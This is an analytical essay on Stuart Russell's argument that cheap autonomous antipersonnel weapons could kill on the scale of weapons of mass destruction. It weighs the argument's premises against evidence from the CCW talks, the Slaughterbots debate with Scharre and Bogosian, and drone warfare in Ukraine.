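# The scalable weapons argument: are autonomous weapons weapons of mass destruction?

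## What autonomous weapons are and how the argument arose

The scalable weapons argument is a case for banning small, cheap weapons that find and attack people on their own. Its advocates hold that because no person has to steer or supervise each weapon, a few people could launch a great many at once and kill on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction. That category traditionally covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. The best-known advocate is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, has organised and funded much of the campaigning. Since 2015, Russell and the institute have aimed the argument mainly at the governments that discuss autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva.

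### The definition

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, a paper for the UN Human Rights Council, gave almost the same definition and noted that both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch endorsed it. People still program the weapon's goals and decide to launch it, but the weapon selects the particular target and the moment to use force. Heyns also considered weapons that a person monitors and can override. He thought that some of these would be autonomous in practice, whatever their makers called them, because the machine may decide far faster than its supervisor can follow.

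In a 2022 essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Russell compared an autonomous weapon to a chess program. People write the program and start it, but they do not choose its moves. The game soon reaches positions that nobody has ever seen, and the program calculates from the board where to move and which enemy piece to take. An autonomous weapon does the same with what its camera picks up, which is information that the person who launched it did not have at the time. None of this requires consciousness or malice, although the word "autonomous" suggests a machine with a will of its own. Russell had already encountered this misunderstanding. He told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that a very senior US defence official had consulted his experts and reported that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the murderous computer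 system in the *Terminator* films.

Some governments use a stricter definition of autonomy. Russell told a House of Lords inquiry that the British government reserves "autonomous" for machines that can accept "higher-level intent" and calls most of what other countries consider autonomous weapons "automated" (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). On Russell's reading, Britain can therefore promise never to build autonomous weapons while giving up only weapons that may never exist. Definitions already differed at a UN meeting in 2015. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015) records the British delegation's view that lethal autonomous weapons "do not exist and may never exist". At the same meeting, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told delegates that weapons able to select targets without human intervention already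 existed.

Remotely piloted drones fall outside the definition because a person steers the aircraft over a video link, picks the target and fires. Missile defences are autonomous, since they choose what to shoot at without waiting for a person, but Russell leaves them aside because they target missiles rather than people. The argument also applies less strongly to some autonomous weapons that could kill people. Russell told Crowder that the mass-destruction property matters much less in submarine warfare or aerial combat, and that a treaty might permit autonomy there. The argument is about small antipersonnel autonomous weapons, which are cheap and meant to kill individual people.

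### The treaty and the rule of distinction

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty against weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its members add protocols on particular kinds of weapon and decide by consensus, so a few governments can block an agreement. The CCW had 128 states parties in November 2026. That month they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

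Much of the early debate was about distinction, the rule in the law of war that parties to a conflict may aim attacks at combatants and military objects but not at civilians. By extension, the rule bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The obvious question seemed to be whether an autonomous weapon could tell a soldier from a civilian.

### From accidents to scale

The first large campaign asked the same question. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report against "killer robots", and in April 2013 a coalition of nongovernmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Human Rights Watch (2013), the coalition's first coordinator, argued at the launch that fully autonomous weapons would be unlikely to comply with the law of war in the most common battlefield conditions.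 It added that nobody would know whom to hold responsible for a robot's actions, and that robots could show no compassion. It also foresaw an arms race, and autocrats who would turn the weapons on their own people, but it did not mention how many weapons one person could launch.

Russell became involved in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch emailed to ask for support and raised the possibility of robots accidentally targeting children playing with toy guns. Russell was puzzled, and suggested starting with a professional code for computer scientists, something like a rule against designing algorithms that can decide to kill people. At the UN, Heyns called for national moratoria that spring. In November the CCW's members, 117 by the count in Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, agreed by consensus to hold a meeting of experts the following May. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots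 called the consensus a rare feat in disarmament diplomacy.

The worry about accidents had brought governments together for talks, but Russell came to think it "a strategic mistake". An objection to inaccurate machines invites the reply that engineers will build accurate ones. American and British delegations gave more or less that reply, contending that automatic target identification could make attacks more precise and so reduce the risk to civilians. At the 2015 meeting Greece asked, for the sake of argument, what the legal basis for a ban would be if the weapons could fully comply with the law of war, a question that has no good answer if the whole case for a ban is that the weapons can't tell civilians from combatants.

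Russell objected that this reply assumes armies would use autonomous weapons in the same places, as often and against the same people as they now use soldiers or drones. In *Robots in war*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Russell (2016) likened this to assuming that armies would fire cruise missiles only where they once threw spears. If autonomous weapons make new kinds of attack possible, or let new kinds of attacker carry out attacks, civilian deaths could rise even as each weapon becomes more accurate.

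The older argument, which rests on legal doubts about accuracy, does seem to have held some governments back. In evidence to the House of Lords, Russell said that most AI researchers were surprised at how slowly autonomous weapons had arrived. He attributed part of the delay to officials' fear of breaking the law of war, above all by failing to distinguish civilians from combatants, the danger Heyns had warned of in 2013. But this argument can restrain governments only while machines are bad at recognising people, whereas an objection about scale gets stronger as the machines improve.

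### The 2015 address

Russell had a chance to change the subject of the debate at the CCW's second meeting of experts, which 90 countries attended in Geneva from 13 to 17 April 2015. He spoke on the first afternoon. His task was to explain autonomy, judge whether autonomous weapons were feasible, and weigh the arguments for and against them.

Russell told delegates that the definition of autonomy was "straight-forward" and should be no obstacle to agreement. But Welsh (2015), in *Battle lines drawn around the legality of 'killer robots'*, found that the delegations still had no common meaning for the word at the end of the week. Russell also faced disagreement on his own side about how soon the weapons could be built. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel peace laureates said they were 20 to 30 years away, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops".

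Russell introduced the scale argument in the third part of the talk. According to Welsh, he held that whether robots can comply with the law of war is the wrong question, and that the consequences of a robotic arms race matter more. A campaigner who covered the session for The New Atlantis (2015) heard him ask what the end point of such a race would be, and whether the human race would want it. In 2022, Russell said the answer he had in mind was "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". Neither Welsh nor the campaigner mentions that phrase in their accounts of the talk, so it is unclear how bluntly he made the point at the time.

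Russell doubted that morality and honour would move the governments that mattered, especially when each distrusted the morality and honour of the others, so he appealed to national self-interest. He argued that powerful states have the most to lose from a weapon that lets weak states and armed groups kill on a huge scale. He cites biological weapons as a precedent. In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that these weapons would become a cheap and widely available means of mass extermination. Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, became convinced that they would make the United States less secure, and renounced them in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. The American and British delegations in Geneva were unreceptive to Russell's argument.

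### The open letter and the World Economic Forum article

On 28 July 2015, Russell and his allies took their case to the public with an open letter from AI and robotics researchers, announced at the opening of an international AI conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) described autonomous weapons as feasible "within years, not decades", and excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones from the category. Its signatories predicted that if any major military power pressed ahead, an arms race would be virtually inevitable and autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They argued that armies would mass-produce the weapons because they need no rare or costly raw materials, and that terrorists, dictators and warlords would eventually obtain them. They called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond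 meaningful human control".

Published counts of the signatures differ because people kept signing. In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) reported over 1,700 signatories from AI and robotics research and over 11,000 others on 29 July 2015. Russell counted more than 3,000 researchers and 17,000 others by January 2016, and 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others in 2022.

The letter focuses on how cheap autonomous weapons would be and how widely they would spread. It does not claim that one person could launch thousands of them, and it does not use the words "mass destruction". Those words appeared within days in the title of an invited essay, *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which Scientific American published early that August. Russell set out the reasoning in the World Economic Forum article of January 2016, where he argued that the main strategic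 effect of autonomous weapons comes from their "scalability", meaning that one can increase their impact just by having more of them. He also contrasted them with the Kalashnikov, to which the letter had compared them. He argued that a million rifles can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, with something like a whole state behind those soldiers, whereas a million autonomous weapons would need just a few people to acquire and program them.

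The two comparisons are compatible, but they support different conclusions. If autonomous weapons are like Kalashnikovs because they are cheap and widespread, they are a proliferation problem, like other small arms. They could belong in a class with nuclear or biological weapons only because, unlike Kalashnikovs, they do not each need a soldier to operate them.

### The films

By 2017 Russell had concluded that talks and letters were not getting this across to the public or to officials, and thought a video might. He wrote a one-page outline, which the production company, Space Digital, developed into a script, though by Russell's account not much of the outline survived. The Future of Life Institute funded the film, *Slaughterbots*, which runs just under eight minutes.

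The film has two storylines. In one, the chief executive of a fictional arms manufacturer presents a tiny quadcopter to an applauding audience and promotes it for selective mass attacks. The other follows a series of atrocities for which nobody claims responsibility, whose victims include members of the US Congress and university students in several countries. The production company came up with the sales pitch, and the drone is computer-animated throughout. Russell told Crowder that the makers wanted to show that autonomous weapons automatically bring the capacity for mass destruction, since there is no limit on how many someone can launch.

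The film premiered at the CCW meeting in Geneva in November 2017. Within weeks it had hundreds of thousands of views on YouTube, and by late 2021 the Future of Life Institute claimed more than 70 million. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the chief executive's presentation was real. Stills from the film gradually replaced images of the Terminator in press illustrations. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had sat on the 2015 panel with Russell, published a detailed criticism of the scenario.

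A sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, came out on 30 November 2021, shortly before a CCW review conference. It shows the weapons available to any group that wants to kill a chosen set of people. In its press release, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), the Future of Life Institute answered critics who had called the first film unrealistic. It said that such weapons had appeared on the battlefield since 2017 and that similar, easily made ones were in development. That is a fair reply to anyone who thought the technology was decades away, but the film's warning depends on thousands of weapons launched together, and a weapon that picks its own target in one battle is still far from that.

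## Why removing the operator would let killing scale

The wording of the argument changes between Russell's articles, the Future of Life Institute's web pages and the films, but the reasoning stays much the same. It has four premises, the last of which is also the conclusion:

1. An autonomous weapon needs no operator during the attack.
2. Without a crew, a lethal unit can be small and cheap.
3. Money and manufacture, rather than trained people, therefore limit how many weapons can attack at once.
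4. A small group could therefore kill as many people as a weapon of mass destruction can.

The first premise follows from the definition of an autonomous weapon, and the third follows almost directly from the first. The word "scalable" comes from computing. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell gave the example of Google, which answers billions of queries by buying more computers, without hiring billions of people. Jones (2021), in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped*, drew the same contrast with guns that Russell had drawn with the Kalashnikov. An essay written for the institute, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, extends the contrast to tanks and aircraft, where deaths rise roughly in line with the number of people involved. A bomber crew can kill far more people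 than the same number of riflemen, but each additional bomber still needs its own crew.

The second premise explains why Russell worries about small antipersonnel weapons and not about robotic tanks. "I'm not too worried about vast autonomous swarms of battle tanks," he said in Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*. A new American M1A2 tank cost around $9 million, and he pointed out there are far cheaper ways to flatten a city. Removing the crew saves some space and weight, but the tank is still large and expensive, so a buyer would run out of money long before running out of trained people. A weapon meant to kill one person can be much smaller than anything that has to carry a soldier.

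But a remotely piloted drone has no crew on board either, and it is already small and cheap. Autonomy currently adds to its price. In Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*, Andrii Chulyk, who runs the Ukrainian firm Sine Engineering, estimates that a drone that finds and destroys a target as part of a swarm costs $2,000 to $3,000. A piloted night drone that can lock on to a target costs about $700. The institute's essay assumed $100 per weapon in mass production. The comparison is rough, because Chulyk was pricing a battlefield drone, which has a harder job. But at his price, a million weapons would cost two to three billion dollars, which a state could afford but almost no one else could.

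### Counting operators and arrivals

If one operator can handle k weapons at a time, an attack with N weapons needs N/k operators. Russell speculated that one shipping container could hold a million weapons.

| Weapons per operator (k) | Operators for 10,000 weapons | Operators for 1,000,000 weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 20 | 500 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

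Even if each operator controlled a hundred weapons, an attack with a million weapons would need 10,000 operators, about as many people as an army division. An attack with 10,000 weapons would need only a hundred operators, so a fairly small organisation could mount one without full autonomy.

One person may not be able to handle a hundred weapons. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare who appeared on the podcast with Russell, noted that a security guard can watch some 50 video feeds because nothing is happening in most of them. In battle everything moves and people try to hide, and Kallenborn concluded that humans cannot manage huge numbers of drones. If each weapon takes t minutes of a person's attention and the whole attack has to happen within T minutes, one person can handle k = T/t weapons. One minute of attention for each of a million weapons comes to nearly 700 days of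 continuous work. As long as t is above zero, the number of people needed grows with the number of weapons. Autonomy in the strict sense brings t to zero, which is why Russell treats scale as a consequence of autonomy and not merely of cheap drones.

The number of weapons launched is a poor guide to the number of deaths. If each weapon can kill at most one person, deaths cannot exceed the number of weapons that reach a target. Russell has written that an autonomous weapon that works 80% of the time would be "perfectly adequate according to military standards". At that rate, 10,000 weapons could kill at most 8,000 people. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, reports that 75% of some types of drone made today never reach their targets, which would reduce the maximum to 2,500.

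These percentages measure different things. Russell was talking about whether the machine does its job, while Choussat's figure includes drones that defenders jam or shoot down over a battlefield, many of them steered by radio. Choussat expects autonomy to prevent some of those losses. Russell's answer to unreliability is to send three weapons in place of one, but this works well only if the three fail independently, which copies of the same software may not do. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that the performance of AI targeting can drop rapidly outside the conditions it was trained in, sometimes because of differences that a person would think irrelevant. Kallenborn raised the further danger that one drone in a swarm could pass its mistake on to 10,000 others.

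A weapon that arrives may also fail to kill anyone, because it may find nobody there, pick the same person as another weapon, or only wound. In the online exchange *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, a critic of the institute's essay pointed out that few people are outdoors at any given time, even at rush hour, and most are inside buildings or vehicles. The essay's author called this analysis highly speculative. It is, but so is the assumption that each weapon that arrives kills one person, which is why 8,000 and 2,500 are upper limits.

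### How far war drones still need people

Russia's long-range strikes on Ukraine show that large drone attacks do not always require pilots. According to Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), Russia makes thousands of Shahed-type attack drones a month and sends hundreds in a single raid. They generally follow preassigned routes, so the third premise already largely holds for them. But each flies to a place that a person chose. People move, so a weapon meant to kill a particular kind of person needs either a pilot or the ability to find its own target.

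Most of the small drones that hunt soldiers and vehicles still have pilots. Choussat wrote in July 2026 that people fly them by radio or through a fibre-optic cable, and that software takes over only for the last part of the attack. The Snake Island Institute also found in 2025 that Russian and Ukrainian systems remained "primarily operator-driven" despite claims of full autonomy. There are probably exceptions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite reports that the Lancet, a Russian weapon used widely in Ukraine, can pick targets for itself. They add that weapons of this type may switch between a mode in which a person authorises the strike and one in which the software carries it out. An outside observer would have trouble telling which mode a strike used.

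Choussat's explanation for the pilots is that soldiers need a person to tell a camouflaged friend from an enemy, see through decoys and find a vehicle's weak point. An attacker who did not care which people died could manage without most of these abilities. The slow progress of autonomy at the front is therefore good evidence about war between armies, but weaker evidence about the massacres of civilians that Russell has in mind.

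Ukrainian units have increased the number of drones that one person can handle. The best-documented case is the software of Swarmer, a Ukrainian company. After launch, the drones coordinate the timing of their strikes with one another, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, although Swarmer says that humans approve the strikes. An officer told Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter, that a standard mission takes a planner, an operator and a navigator, where it used to take nine people. The officer's unit typically flies three drones at a time, so it has gone from three people per drone to one, counting everyone on the mission. Other units have flown up to eight drones at a time, and tests have reached 25.

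Swarmer's chief executive has said that one operator could potentially control 20 drones or more, but acknowledged in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) that the numbers in practice were lower. Lasar's Group, a leading Ukrainian drone unit, assigns up to five heavy bomber drones to one pilot. The pilot connects to each bomber only for the few minutes it takes to line up the strike, though the target can be more than 25 minutes' flight away. The newest official example uses unarmed cargo drones. In the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published in November, an operator marks an area on a map, the system works out routes for a group of drones, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. The battalion using the system doubled its deliveries within a month.

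Most of these savings come from automating the journey. Pilots used to spend most of a mission flying to the target and back, which was the easy part to automate. Someone still has to spend the final minutes deciding what to hit. Until software does that too, the number of operators per weapon will fall without reaching zero. At five weapons per operator, Russell's container would still need 200,000 operators. Swarmer's stated goal is to replace all drone operators. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, found clear progress in the field but nobody willing to predict when the shift would be complete.

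Coordination between drones is a separate capability, also at an early stage. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that forces in Ukraine have not used swarms on any meaningful scale. This does limited damage to Russell's argument, because none of the four premises requires the weapons to coordinate. Without coordination, thousands of autonomous weapons would waste effort on the same victims, but they would still need no operators.

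### The people who are not operators

Even a fully autonomous weapon needs people to build, store, move and launch it. Jones writes that the harm depends "solely" on the quantity of weapons and that a single person could activate a swarm. At most, that is true of the attack itself. Swarmer's chief executive said that physical preparation, rather than software, is the main limit on how many drones a unit can use, because each drone needs a team. Yevhen Lesin, of a Ukrainian brigade that specialises in drones, warned that launching drones automatically from ground robots increases the number of people needed.

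Practice makes launch preparation faster. A Ukrainian soldier told Michigan Public (2026) that setting up long-range launches used to take half a day and now resembles a Formula 1 pit stop, though pit stops are fast because they use a large crew.

Most people in an army support the fighting rather than take part in it. *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, Scott's critique of a BBC lecture Russell gave in 2021, reproduces figures for the US Army in which combat troops fall from 28% of total strength in 1918 to 11% in Iraq in 2005. Removing that 11% would leave nearly nine-tenths of the army, though fewer support staff would then be needed, since much of their work is feeding, housing and transporting soldiers, and machines need none of that. Smaller weapons also need less support. Russell has heard that a large remotely piloted aircraft can take up to 15 people for launch, recovery, maintenance,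 navigation and other tasks, whereas a small organisation can manage drones the size of a pizza box. But the number of support staff still grows with the number of weapons, even if the number of operators does not.

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's raid on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, used both software and human pilots to fly its drones. RUSI calls it "swarm-like" because the drones used machine vision and autopilot software, and news coverage often treated it as a preview of swarm warfare. In the President of Ukraine's *A Brilliant Operation Was Carried Out on Enemy Territory* (2025), Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones "with a corresponding number of drone operators involved". Vasyl Malyuk, the head of Ukraine's security service, gave a compatible account in Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU chief on 'Operation Spiderweb'* (2025), saying he gathered his best pilots early that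 morning and assigned each a specific plane. Neither man gave a headcount. Their accounts suggest about one pilot per drone, but that estimate rests mainly on Zelensky's phrase, and a pilot could have flown more than one drone in turn.

The attack took a year and a half to prepare, and pilots were not the main constraint on an operation of that size. Full autonomy might have removed the need for about a hundred pilots on the day, but Ukraine would still have needed the planners, builders and drivers who got the drones there.

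### Are trained pilots really the bottleneck?

The third premise is somewhat weaker if armies can train pilots in large numbers. A state with 10,000 trained pilots could in principle fly 10,000 piloted drones at once, matching the scale of the smaller example above without autonomy. The number of pilots limits killing even less over a long war, because a pilot who loses one drone can launch another. Choussat attributes 80% of the casualties in the war in Ukraine to drone strikes, the great majority of them by drones with human pilots. People can evidently kill on a very large scale with piloted drones over several years.

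Yet the forces with the most experience still complain of a shortage of pilots. Swarmer markets its software as an answer to a lack of qualified pilots, which it calls the key problem at the front. Lasar's Group has trained its own pilots since 2022, and members told LB.ua (2026) that the unit gave up its secrecy because it needed more people and money to grow. The unit also gives one pilot five bombers to save personnel, which it would not need to do if pilots were easy to find. Pilots may not be the only shortage, though, since the unit also needed money.

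Mass training therefore weakens the premise for states, which can pay for pilots and have time to teach them. It does little to help a group of twenty people who want to launch thousands of weapons on one day. They could not operate that many weapons themselves, and autonomy would remove that barrier. They would still have to obtain, prepare and launch the weapons, and the case for the fourth premise depends on how hard that would be.

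### Fewer people who can refuse

Human operators can refuse to carry out an attack. Human Rights Watch's 2013 email to Russell described human compassion as "an important check on the killing of civilians". According to the institute's essay, designers face a dilemma, because a weapon that could disobey its user would be dangerous for that reason, but a weapon that always obeys removes "an existing barrier to unconscionable military acts". At one pilot per weapon, someone who orders a massacre with 10,000 drones needs 10,000 pilots to go along with it, and some of them may refuse, desert or warn the victims. With autonomous weapons, that person may not need anyone else's agreement at the moment of attack.

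The usual reply is that human soldiers are a doubtful safeguard. They kill civilians without orders, out of fear, anger or revenge, and a machine has none of these motives. A government that wanted to obey the law of war might control its weapons more reliably than its troops. This reply is reasonable for unordered killing, but it does not help when the order is criminal, and the attacks in Russell's argument are all ordered. The strongest reply in those cases is that soldiers have often carried out such orders, so the check was never strong.

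Secrecy can also keep people from objecting to an attack, even without autonomy. Malyuk said that the people who made the drones for Operation Spiderweb, built the containers and transported them did not know what they were for, so they had no chance to object. The pilots did know, because each received a target before the attack began, but an autonomous version of the raid would not have needed pilots.

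## Whether such weapons could kill on a mass scale

The fourth premise is that a small group could kill as many people as a weapon of mass destruction can. Even if the weapons need no operators, somebody has to make them in great numbers, the group has to obtain them and organise an attack, and the attack has to succeed against whatever defences people have. Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group behind the US policy on autonomy in weapons, doubted all of this. In December 2017, a month after the film *Slaughterbots* premiered, he published *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He thought the film was effective propaganda but "very much science fiction".

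Scharre agreed that the technology existed. His objection was that the film's story depends on four further assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reproduces:

1. Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones for use as weapons of mass destruction.
2. Nobody has an effective defence against them.
3. Governments cannot stop terrorists from getting military-grade weapons.
4. Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

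Scharre said these ranged from "questionable, at best" to "completely fanciful". Russell replied in the same magazine in January 2018, with Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute and two of its founders, the physicists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark. They wrote that they and many other experts still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction.

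Scharre ended the exchange in February with *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*. He observed that people can agree about what is technically feasible and still disagree about what will happen, because so much depends on "sociology, politics, and how human institutions react to technology". This applies to the present dispute, in which only the assumption about defences is mainly a matter of engineering, and whether that assumption holds also depends a lot on what governments are willing to pay for.

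### Mass production

Russell agrees, telling Breaking Defense in 2019 that the technology for a working prototype already existed and that the obstacle to a large threat was mass production. At present, mass production probably requires a government, or a company working for one.

According to Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, the January reply argued that nations may have an incentive to build large drone forces. Events have borne this out, since Russia alone now makes thousands of long-range attack drones a month. But governments are building these forces to fight other armed forces and strike chosen sites. Scharre's first assumption was about weapons meant for mass killing, so a large drone industry is only indirect evidence for it.

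Kyle Bogosian, a critic of the campaign against autonomous weapons, debated Aguirre in a 2020 exchange, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*. Bogosian wrote that three years after the film, nobody seemed to be publicly developing drones like the ones in it, which suggested that they were not so easy to make or so useful. Aguirre answered that the film was a speculative warning, like *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war, and that the absence of a nuclear war since did not make the risk unreal. He also cited the Kargu, a Turkish drone, as a sign that lethal autonomous weapons are fairly easy to develop. But the Kargu is a weapon for soldiers to use in battle, so it does not really answer Bogosian's point.

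By July 2026 the engineering seemed less of an obstacle. Choussat argued that a weapon for killing people indiscriminately needs much less autonomy than a battlefield weapon, and that the technology was ready or very nearly ready. He thought "ethics and military opportunity cost" were holding such weapons back more than any basic engineering problem. He granted that most countries have no motive to build them, because armies benefit from weapons that can discriminate between targets, and he expected the great powers to gain little from them. He worried about weaker states that might want a deterrent against a stronger enemy or a cheap way to arm a proxy force.

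One of Choussat's readers found the weapons less alarming because they could serve as a deterrent. The reader argued that countries have kept weapons of mass destruction mainly for defence, and that small states would do the same with drones. Choussat replied that the world had been lucky that nuclear weapons need scarce materials and heavy industry, and that he would not expect the same restraint if many more people had them. Neither disputed that a weak state could build such a force.

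The cost is also in dispute. In the essay that started the 2020 exchange, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre assumed that each weapon would cost $100 and that half would work, then doubled the result to cover delivery. This gave $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths, which he considered as cost-effective as a nuclear strike on a city and far cheaper to develop. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a chapter for a book on global catastrophic risk, judged instead that production limits and costs still left swarms of autonomous weapons uncompetitive with existing means of mass destruction.

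The estimated cost of killing on a mass scale depends mostly on the price per weapon. The Ukrainian manufacturer Chulyk quoted $2,000 to $3,000 for an autonomous battlefield drone. At that price, with Aguirre's other assumptions unchanged, 100,000 deaths would cost between $800 million and $1.2 billion. By Aguirre's figures a nuclear warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, so a state that already had nuclear weapons would save nothing. A state without them might save money, because developing nuclear weapons costs billions. This fits Choussat's view that weak states would be the most likely buyers. A simpler weapon could well be cheaper than Chulyk's, but nobody has shown that a factory can make one for $100.

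### Defences

Scharre was most confident about defences. Mind Matters reports that he called the idea that people would be helpless a "farce". He argued that every military technology has a countermeasure and that the US government was already working on several against small drones. He added that even chicken wire would stop the drones in the film. In 2019 he told Breaking Defense that a bigger threat would give people more reason to invest in countermeasures. According to Turchin's summary, the January reply was that defence against drones is not easy.

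The war in Ukraine has since provided some evidence for both sides. Defences work, since three-quarters of some types of drone never reach their targets. But drones still cause most of the casualties, even though soldiers have had years to adapt. A defence can stop most of an attack and still leave many people dead. Aguirre described serious weapons of mass destruction as those that cause more than 1,000 casualties. If each weapon that gets through kills one person, defenders facing 10,000 weapons would have to stop over 90% of them to keep deaths below 1,000.

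Civilians also have much less protection than soldiers. Choussat concluded that the available defences can protect particular places but cannot easily cover a whole city, and that they must be in place before an attack. He notes that they can also be expensive, as the United States has spent millions of dollars intercepting Iranian-designed Shahed drones that cost tens of thousands each. Several readers thought he underrated the defenders. One pointed out that defenders can use the same cheap autonomous technology. This reader expected defences to catch up, though perhaps late, as they had after earlier military inventions. Another observed that people will live under nets for a very long time if the nets keep them alive.

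Bogosian's 2020 argument relied less on equipment. He argued that small drones have a short range, which limits the area they can threaten from one place, and that people would notice an attack, warn one another and stay indoors until it ended. Aguirre objected that Bogosian considered only drones, and assumed that the weapons would improve little and that governments would be willing and able to protect every vulnerable place. He added that even if Bogosian were right, society would pay heavily for the defences and live with the fear. Bogosian replied that some of the limits he had described would apply without any preparation, and that anyone who imagines better weapons should also imagine better defences.

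Bogosian's reasoning is persuasive for a single surprise attack with the small drones of 2020. It is less persuasive for a state that could keep attacking for weeks, and Choussat expects that even one attack could last much longer than Bogosian assumed. Neither had a real case to study. The evidence from Ukraine concerns soldiers at the front and larger drones, so it gives only a rough idea of what would happen in a city.

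### Access for terrorists

Scharre thought governments could keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, but he also wrote that the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons was "already too ubiquitous to stop". These claims are compatible because a group might convert a few hobby drones itself, but it would need a factory, or somebody else's stockpile, to get thousands. Scharre used the second claim to argue against a ban, which he said would not stop terrorists from making their own crude weapons.

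In reply, Russell told Breaking Defense that without a ban, companies could legally mass-produce the weapons until they were as easy to obtain as assault rifles. He thought a treaty could prevent open mass production and inspectors could detect secret attempts. So he and Scharre could both accept that nobody will stop the occasional homemade weapon, but they disagreed about whether factory-made ones would reach terrorists.

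Bogosian argued that producing hundreds of thousands of fully autonomous drones would take a significant industrial effort, which "a nonstate actor" could not manage. He also thought it unrealistic that an army would build weapons for mass murder and then lose them to terrorists. In reply, Aguirre conceded that for attacks with more than 1,000 casualties, small states that make or buy the weapons are a far greater risk than a terrorist organisation.

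But he expected the weapons to spread beyond those states. Manufacturers would sell them abroad, as Chinese and Turkish companies already sold drones to countries in conflict, and states sometimes pass weapons on, as Syria had done with the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah. He also cited the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure the weapons of the former Soviet Union. These examples are a reply to Bogosian's remark about armies losing weapons, since a government may hand them over on purpose. They are weaker evidence that a group would receive hundreds of thousands at once, because a sponsor would have to trust the group with them and risk retaliation.

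Choussat is more worried about terrorists than Aguirre was. He argues that drones are simple and use ordinary consumer parts, which sanctions have failed to keep from Russia. He also argues that restrictions are hard to enforce on a product with so many legitimate uses. He thinks terrorist groups might build or acquire large numbers of drones, through smuggling or with a state's help. A reader objected that anyone assembling such a force would have to buy enough components for others to notice, so the builder is more likely to be a weak state than a lone attacker or an insurgent group. Choussat replied that the danger would be serious even if the weapons never became cheap enough for armed groups, since small regional conflicts could turn into extremely deadly wars.

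This shift from terrorists to small states weakens the fourth premise as Russell states it. A small state has factories, officials and an army, so it is hardly "a few people". Autonomy would still help its leaders, because they would need fewer pilots and fewer people willing to obey orders. But other governments can threaten, sanction or bargain with a state in ways that would not work on an unknown group.

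### Large attacks by terrorists

The January reply had argued that terrorists could obtain many drones and use them in a coordinated attack. In his closing reply, Scharre expected drone attacks by non-state actors to become more common. He cited two recent attacks, one with 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and one with three remote-controlled boats on a Saudi-flagged oil tanker in the Red Sea. He predicted larger attacks with more autonomy, and eventually with drones that coordinate among themselves, but he thought such groups were unlikely ever to launch attacks large enough for the drones to reasonably be called weapons of mass destruction.

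The attack in Syria supports a modest version of that reply. Turchin puts the number of drones at 31 and cites estimates that each cost about $200 and that the attack did millions of dollars of damage. In early 2018, an armed group could evidently organise a cheap attack with a dozen or more drones. An attack with 10,000 would still be hundreds of times larger, and drones become harder to store, prepare and keep secret as their number grows.

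Even Ukraine's state security service needed a year and a half to prepare Operation Spiderweb, an attack with 117 drones. A group that wanted to kill civilians close to home would have an easier task, because the Ukrainians had to reach guarded air bases deep inside an enemy country. But there is no evidence on record that twenty people could manage thousands of weapons, and in 2026 Choussat still described mass drone attacks by terrorists as something to prepare for.

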